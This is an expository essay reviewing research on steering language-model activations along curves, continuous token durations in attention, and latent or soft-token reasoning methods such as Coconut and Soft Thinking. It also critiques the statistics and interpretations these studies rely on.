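Researchers can directly test whether a point between two concepts means anything by putting it in place of one of a model's own vectors, letting the model finish its computation and looking at the output. Matching distances can't show this. Such experiments are called steering, and most of them move the vector in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along straight lines with steering along curves.

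### From Monday to Thursday along a curve

They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Seven starting days and seven intervals make 49 questions, and each weekday is the answer to seven of them. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Take the model's vector at the last token of each question, from a late layer, and average the vectors of the questions that share an answer.
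2. Fit a spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces, that passes exactly through the seven averages and closes into a loop.
3. Average the model's output probabilities for the same groups of questions, and fit a second loop through those averages.
4. Move along the first loop in small steps, insert each point into the model, and check whether the outputs follow the second loop.

They did the same for months, letters and ages, with open curves for the last two.

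The second loop needs a distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q. Wurgaft and colleagues used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

Suppose the model gives the right day a probability of 0.8 and each of its neighbours 0.1. The distance between the outputs for Friday and Saturday is then 0.66. It is 0.95 for Friday and Sunday, and 1, the maximum, for Friday and Monday. The circular order of the outputs therefore comes from the small probabilities that the model gives to the days next to the right one.

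The table shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the map between the two curves is close to a scaled isometry. But distance along a curve is the sum of the gaps between neighboring items, so two curves that pass through the same items in the same order will usually have strongly correlated distances. If one curve spaces five letters evenly and another makes every second gap twice as long, the distances between pairs of letters on the two curves still have a correlation of 0.97.

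The weekday correlation also depends on the splines. Seven averages give only 21 distances, so the researchers added four interpolated points between each pair of days, 84 in all. At most 21 of the roughly 3,800 distances in the correlation are between two real averages. The 91 ages needed no extra points, so their correlation doesn't have this problem.

When the researchers steered along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight line, it often jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". They also added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve along each route. The total for weekdays was 0.34 with curved steering and 0.93 with straight-line steering, and across the four tasks curved steering did 2.8 times better on average. Part of this advantage may come from the procedure, because straight-line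 steering replaced the model's entire vector, while curved steering changed only 64 components.

The orderly sequence is also less surprising than it looks, because the curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. If each weekday had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the days would have no geometric order. A straight path from Monday to Thursday would then jump from one to the other, since its midpoint would contain nothing of Tuesday or Wednesday. A spline through the seven vectors would still produce the days in whatever order it connected them, whether calendar or alphabetical. In the real experiment, the researchers took the order of weekdays and months from the model's vectors, but supplied the order of letters and ages themselves.

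A test in the opposite direction gives better evidence. The researchers started with a straight path between two averages and used an optimiser to adjust it until the outputs followed the output curve. The optimiser had no access to the activation curve, yet the path moved towards it. On a scale where 1 means the path lies on the activation curve, the adjusted paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for straight lines. So the activation curves capture something about how activations produce outputs, although less completely for ages.

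### What the points between two days mean

When a vector is set halfway between the averages for Monday and Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two days. The measurements could hardly have shown anything else, because the researchers recorded only the probability of each of the seven days and the combined probability of all other outputs. Vectors meaning "Monday evening" and "either Monday or Tuesday" could produce the same output. The second reading fits better with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the hour of the day barely moves a vector around the weekday ring.

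Wurgaft and colleagues also obtained smooth steering in a domain of 25 separate positions with nothing between them, so smooth steering doesn't require a continuous domain. They assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk over it. The model's vectors came to reflect the grid. Distances on a surface fitted to the activations had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on a surface fitted to the outputs, and steering could change the horizontal position while leaving the vertical one almost unchanged.

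Position in space is a better candidate for a continuum. The researchers trained a small video model to predict the next picture of a car in a valley, then moved its vectors from those for one position of the car to those for another. When the vectors followed a fitted curve, the pictures showed the car climbing the hill, but when they followed a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. A viewer can check that the intermediate points mean something, because a car can be halfway up a hill. The correlation of 0.99 for this experiment adds little evidence, however, because the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from distances between the same activation vectors.

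*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes a more modest claim about these curves. It claims only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold exists, not that the model contains a true one, because its data are finite and clustered. Its method trains a network to place activations far apart when they lead to different outputs, and doesn't need labelled averages or a decision about whether the curve should close. The resulting paths stayed closer to natural outputs than those from earlier methods for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but not for letters or ages.

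Curved steering also works for traits that have no obvious order. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used it to change traits such as power-seeking in two small models, and it generally worked better than straight-line steering. They also divided distances along a learned surface by straight-line distances, and treated ratios other than 1 as evidence that activation space isn't flat. But they measured the surface distances in activation space and the straight-line distances between compressed codes for the activations. If decoding tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 even if both spaces were flat.

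### Half an apple

Time can vary continuously too. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, treat a sentence as a function of time in which each token lasts for a certain duration. Ordinary attention adds up contributions from separate tokens, and they replace the sum with an integral:

y(t) = (1/Z) ∫ e^(score(t, s)) v(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

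Here v(s) is the content that attention takes from time s, the score measures its relevance at time t, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. If token k stays constant for a duration Dₖ, the integral becomes a sum again:

y = Σ Dₖ e^(scoreₖ) vₖ / Σ Dₖ e^(scoreₖ).

Duration is therefore just a weight. When every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention, so the researchers could test existing models without retraining them. This weighting repaired the smooth-curve proof of Zhou and colleagues. The input still jumps from one token to the next, and is continuous only in the sense that it has a value at every moment.

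In one test, the models were given the text "apple apple apple apple" and asked how many fruits it mentions. At full duration they answered 4. As the researchers shortened the duration of the words, Llama 3 8B's most likely answer changed to 3, 2 and 1. They repeated this with 200 counting tasks and six models, and counted how many different numbers became the most likely answer at some duration. If a model's answer depended only on the number of tokens, there would be just one. On average there were nearly three, with about 3.6 for the two Llama models but less than 2 for Mistral and the older Gemma. Shortening whole sentences, such as the steps of a tutorial, had a similar effect.

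Marro and colleagues infer that models have a notion of half a token, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose that four apples and one other word have the same attention score. At full duration, the apples receive 4/5 of the attention. At half duration, they receive 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3, the same share as two apples at full duration. The method also moves shortened tokens closer together, so the four half-duration apples take up as much room as two at full duration. A model that represents only whole numbers of apples should then answer 2. The prompts also asked for a single digit, so the models could not answer 2.5.

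Experiments with addition show that the effect depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Llama 2 reads the 13 in 24 + 13 as two tokens, "1" and "3". When both tokens were shortened, the first digit of its answer changed from 3 (as in 37) to 2, as if 13 were a one-digit number. By the strictest criterion, shortening a number had this effect in 77% to 90% of the sums for five of the models, but in only 26% for Llama 3, which reads a two-digit number as one token.

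### Between apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues also moved an input vector in a straight line from "apples" to "bananas". The answer to whether the things are red changed gradually from yes to no, while Llama 3's answer to whether they are fruit stayed yes throughout. When the question was about their most common colour, the answers from Llama 3 and some other models went from red to green to yellow. The researchers take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

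A mixture of two ordinary answers could produce the same result. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the two fruits:

| Colour | Apples | Bananas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Green | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Yellow | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |

Green is the models' top answer in the middle, between apple and banana, because it is the second choice for both fruits. If the answers followed the geometry of colours, the middle answer would be orange, which lies between red and yellow. When the researchers asked the models to repeat the intermediate word, the models produced only words related to apples and bananas.

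Averaging two answers can't explain all the results, though. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about 50 pairs of things. In 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some intermediate point was at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends. The figure was 10% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Llama 3. But a complicated function can go outside that range without representing a new concept.

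The answers also changed unevenly. At the steepest point, they changed on average 6.2 times as fast as they would have at a steady rate over the whole route. This suggests that many routes consist of two fairly stable regions with a narrow boundary between them, as with /r/ and /l/ in speech.

Marro and colleagues conclude that this continuity differs significantly from how people understand language, because models respond to the duration of a written word and treat questions about "apple-bananas" as sensible. If they are right, the continuity of a model's input space is evidence against using the model as a stand-in for human cognition, which is how Zhou and colleagues use it. However, Marro and colleagues tested no people, so their claim about human understanding rests on intuition.

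### Reasoning without choosing words

Researchers chose the intermediate vectors in all of these experiments, but some models produce such vectors themselves while they work on a problem. A model that reasons in text has to pick one token at each step, which discards what its last vector contained about the alternatives. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, which skips this choice by using the model's last vector as its next input. Training gradually replaces written steps with such vectors. Hao and colleagues proposed that one vector could hold several possible next steps, so that the model could explore them side by side. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of search.

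"Continuous" here describes the positions a vector may take. Coconut still reasons one step at a time and computes nothing between steps. A finite set of prompts can reach only finitely many points, as with ordinary text.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, go further and define a "continuous concept space":

C = { Σ αₖ eₖ : every αₖ ≥ 0 and Σ αₖ = 1 },

where eₖ is the vector of token k. The space consists of all weighted averages of token vectors. At each step of reasoning, the weights are the model's own probabilities for the next token. If the model gives 60% to "multiply", with the vector (2, 0), and 40% to "add", with the vector (0, 1), the next input is (1.2, 0.4). Zhang and colleagues compare this to the abstract, fluid concepts of human thought. But the space is continuous only because they defined it to include every mixture, whether or not the mixture means anything.

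Their own tests suggest that much of this space is unusable. QwQ-32B solved 76.9% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with ordinary reasoning. It solved 6.7% when each input was an equal mixture of five likely tokens, although such mixtures also belong to the "concept space". It solved none when its last hidden vector was fed back as the next input, as in Coconut but without Coconut's training.

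The results were much better when the weights were the model's own probabilities. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that QwQ-32B's average score on four sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, with 11.6% fewer tokens. Its score on AIME 2024 rose to 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 problems. Two other models improved by 1.7 and 1.1 points on average. These figures come from the settings that worked best, so they probably overstate the method's benefit.

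The improvement also depends on a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for many steps in a row. When QwQ-32B mixed tokens without this rule, it scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 57.0% on a programming benchmark, compared with 76.9% and 62.0% for ordinary reasoning. Zhang and colleagues don't report ordinary reasoning with the same rule, so the gain may come from stopping in time rather than from mixing tokens.

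### The token that wins

Mixing tokens is supposed to let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Zhang and colleagues justify this with an approximation. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 if the next token is A and 0.1 if it is B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Averaged over both tokens, the probability of the correct answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A single run on the mixture gives about the same number if the model responds to each token in proportion to its weight. If the model responds only to the more heavily weighted token, A, the run gives 0.9.

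Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that models given a mixture of tokens mostly follow the token with the most weight. Across nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B, they compared the model's predictions after a mixture with its predictions after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The predictions after the mixture were usually almost the same as those after the most likely token, and often had almost nothing in common with those after the second.

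This could be because one token usually has most of the probability. So the researchers also picked steps where the two tokens led in different directions and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Traces of both tokens appeared in the first two or three layers, but the first token dominated in later layers. This is much like the clean-up step in vector symbolic architectures, which replaces a noisy mixture with the nearest stored item.

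A model that always follows the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, which may be why plain Soft Thinking did worse than ordinary sampling in their tests. The table gives average scores from August 2025, in per cent, on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because a few of the published averages don't match those scores.

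| Model | Ordinary sampling | Always the likeliest token | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

In the last column, Wu and colleagues added a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each token's probability πᵢ before computing its weight:

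weightᵢ = e^((gᵢ + log πᵢ)/τ) / Σ e^((gⱼ + log πⱼ)/τ).

The paper sets τ to 0.5. With no noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If the second token's noise is larger than the first's by 1, the second token gets the larger weight, 0.77 against 0.23.

The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each token gets the largest weight with exactly its original probability, the same probability with which ordinary sampling would pick it. The noise therefore restores the random choice of one token, and the mixture adds only a trace of the others. If that trace improves the scores, it raises them by between 1.0 and 1.6 points over ordinary sampling.

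Training might teach models to make more use of mixtures. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to noisy mixtures of this kind and reports better results than with ordinary tokens. It also notes that reasoning can still deteriorate or become repetitive when a model is given unfamiliar mixtures.

### Do the vectors carry the reasoning?

Coconut's training could in principle solve this problem, because the model learns to work with its own vectors. But *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing these vectors has little effect on the model's reasoning. The vectors lay far from those of ordinary tokens and tended to reflect superficial shortcuts in the data. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tests whether a chess model uses such vectors as a scratchpad and argues that its trained weights matter more. Training with latent steps could therefore improve a model even if it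 hardly uses the vectors to solve problems.

Researchers can sometimes read several candidate steps out of a single vector, but that doesn't show that the model uses them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of Coconut and a related method, makes the same point in its title.

Coconut is also hard to apply to large models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied it in models with at most about 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues explain that in models with more than about 7 billion, the input vectors and the last layer's vectors usually occupy different spaces, so feeding the last layer's vectors back in as inputs works poorly even after extensive retraining. However, *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (October 2026) still used both Coconut and Soft Thinking as baselines for a new method.

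Latent steps might also help simply by giving a model more time to compute. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) points out that meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. Wang still considers hidden vectors the best default explanation of how models reason, partly because changing particular internal features can improve their answers. But many of the experiments Wang reviews change both the vectors and the amount of computation at the same time.

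Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the latent vectors for one problem with those from another, while keeping the number of steps the same. The answer should shift towards the other problem's answer if the vectors carry the reasoning, but hardly change if only the extra computation matters.
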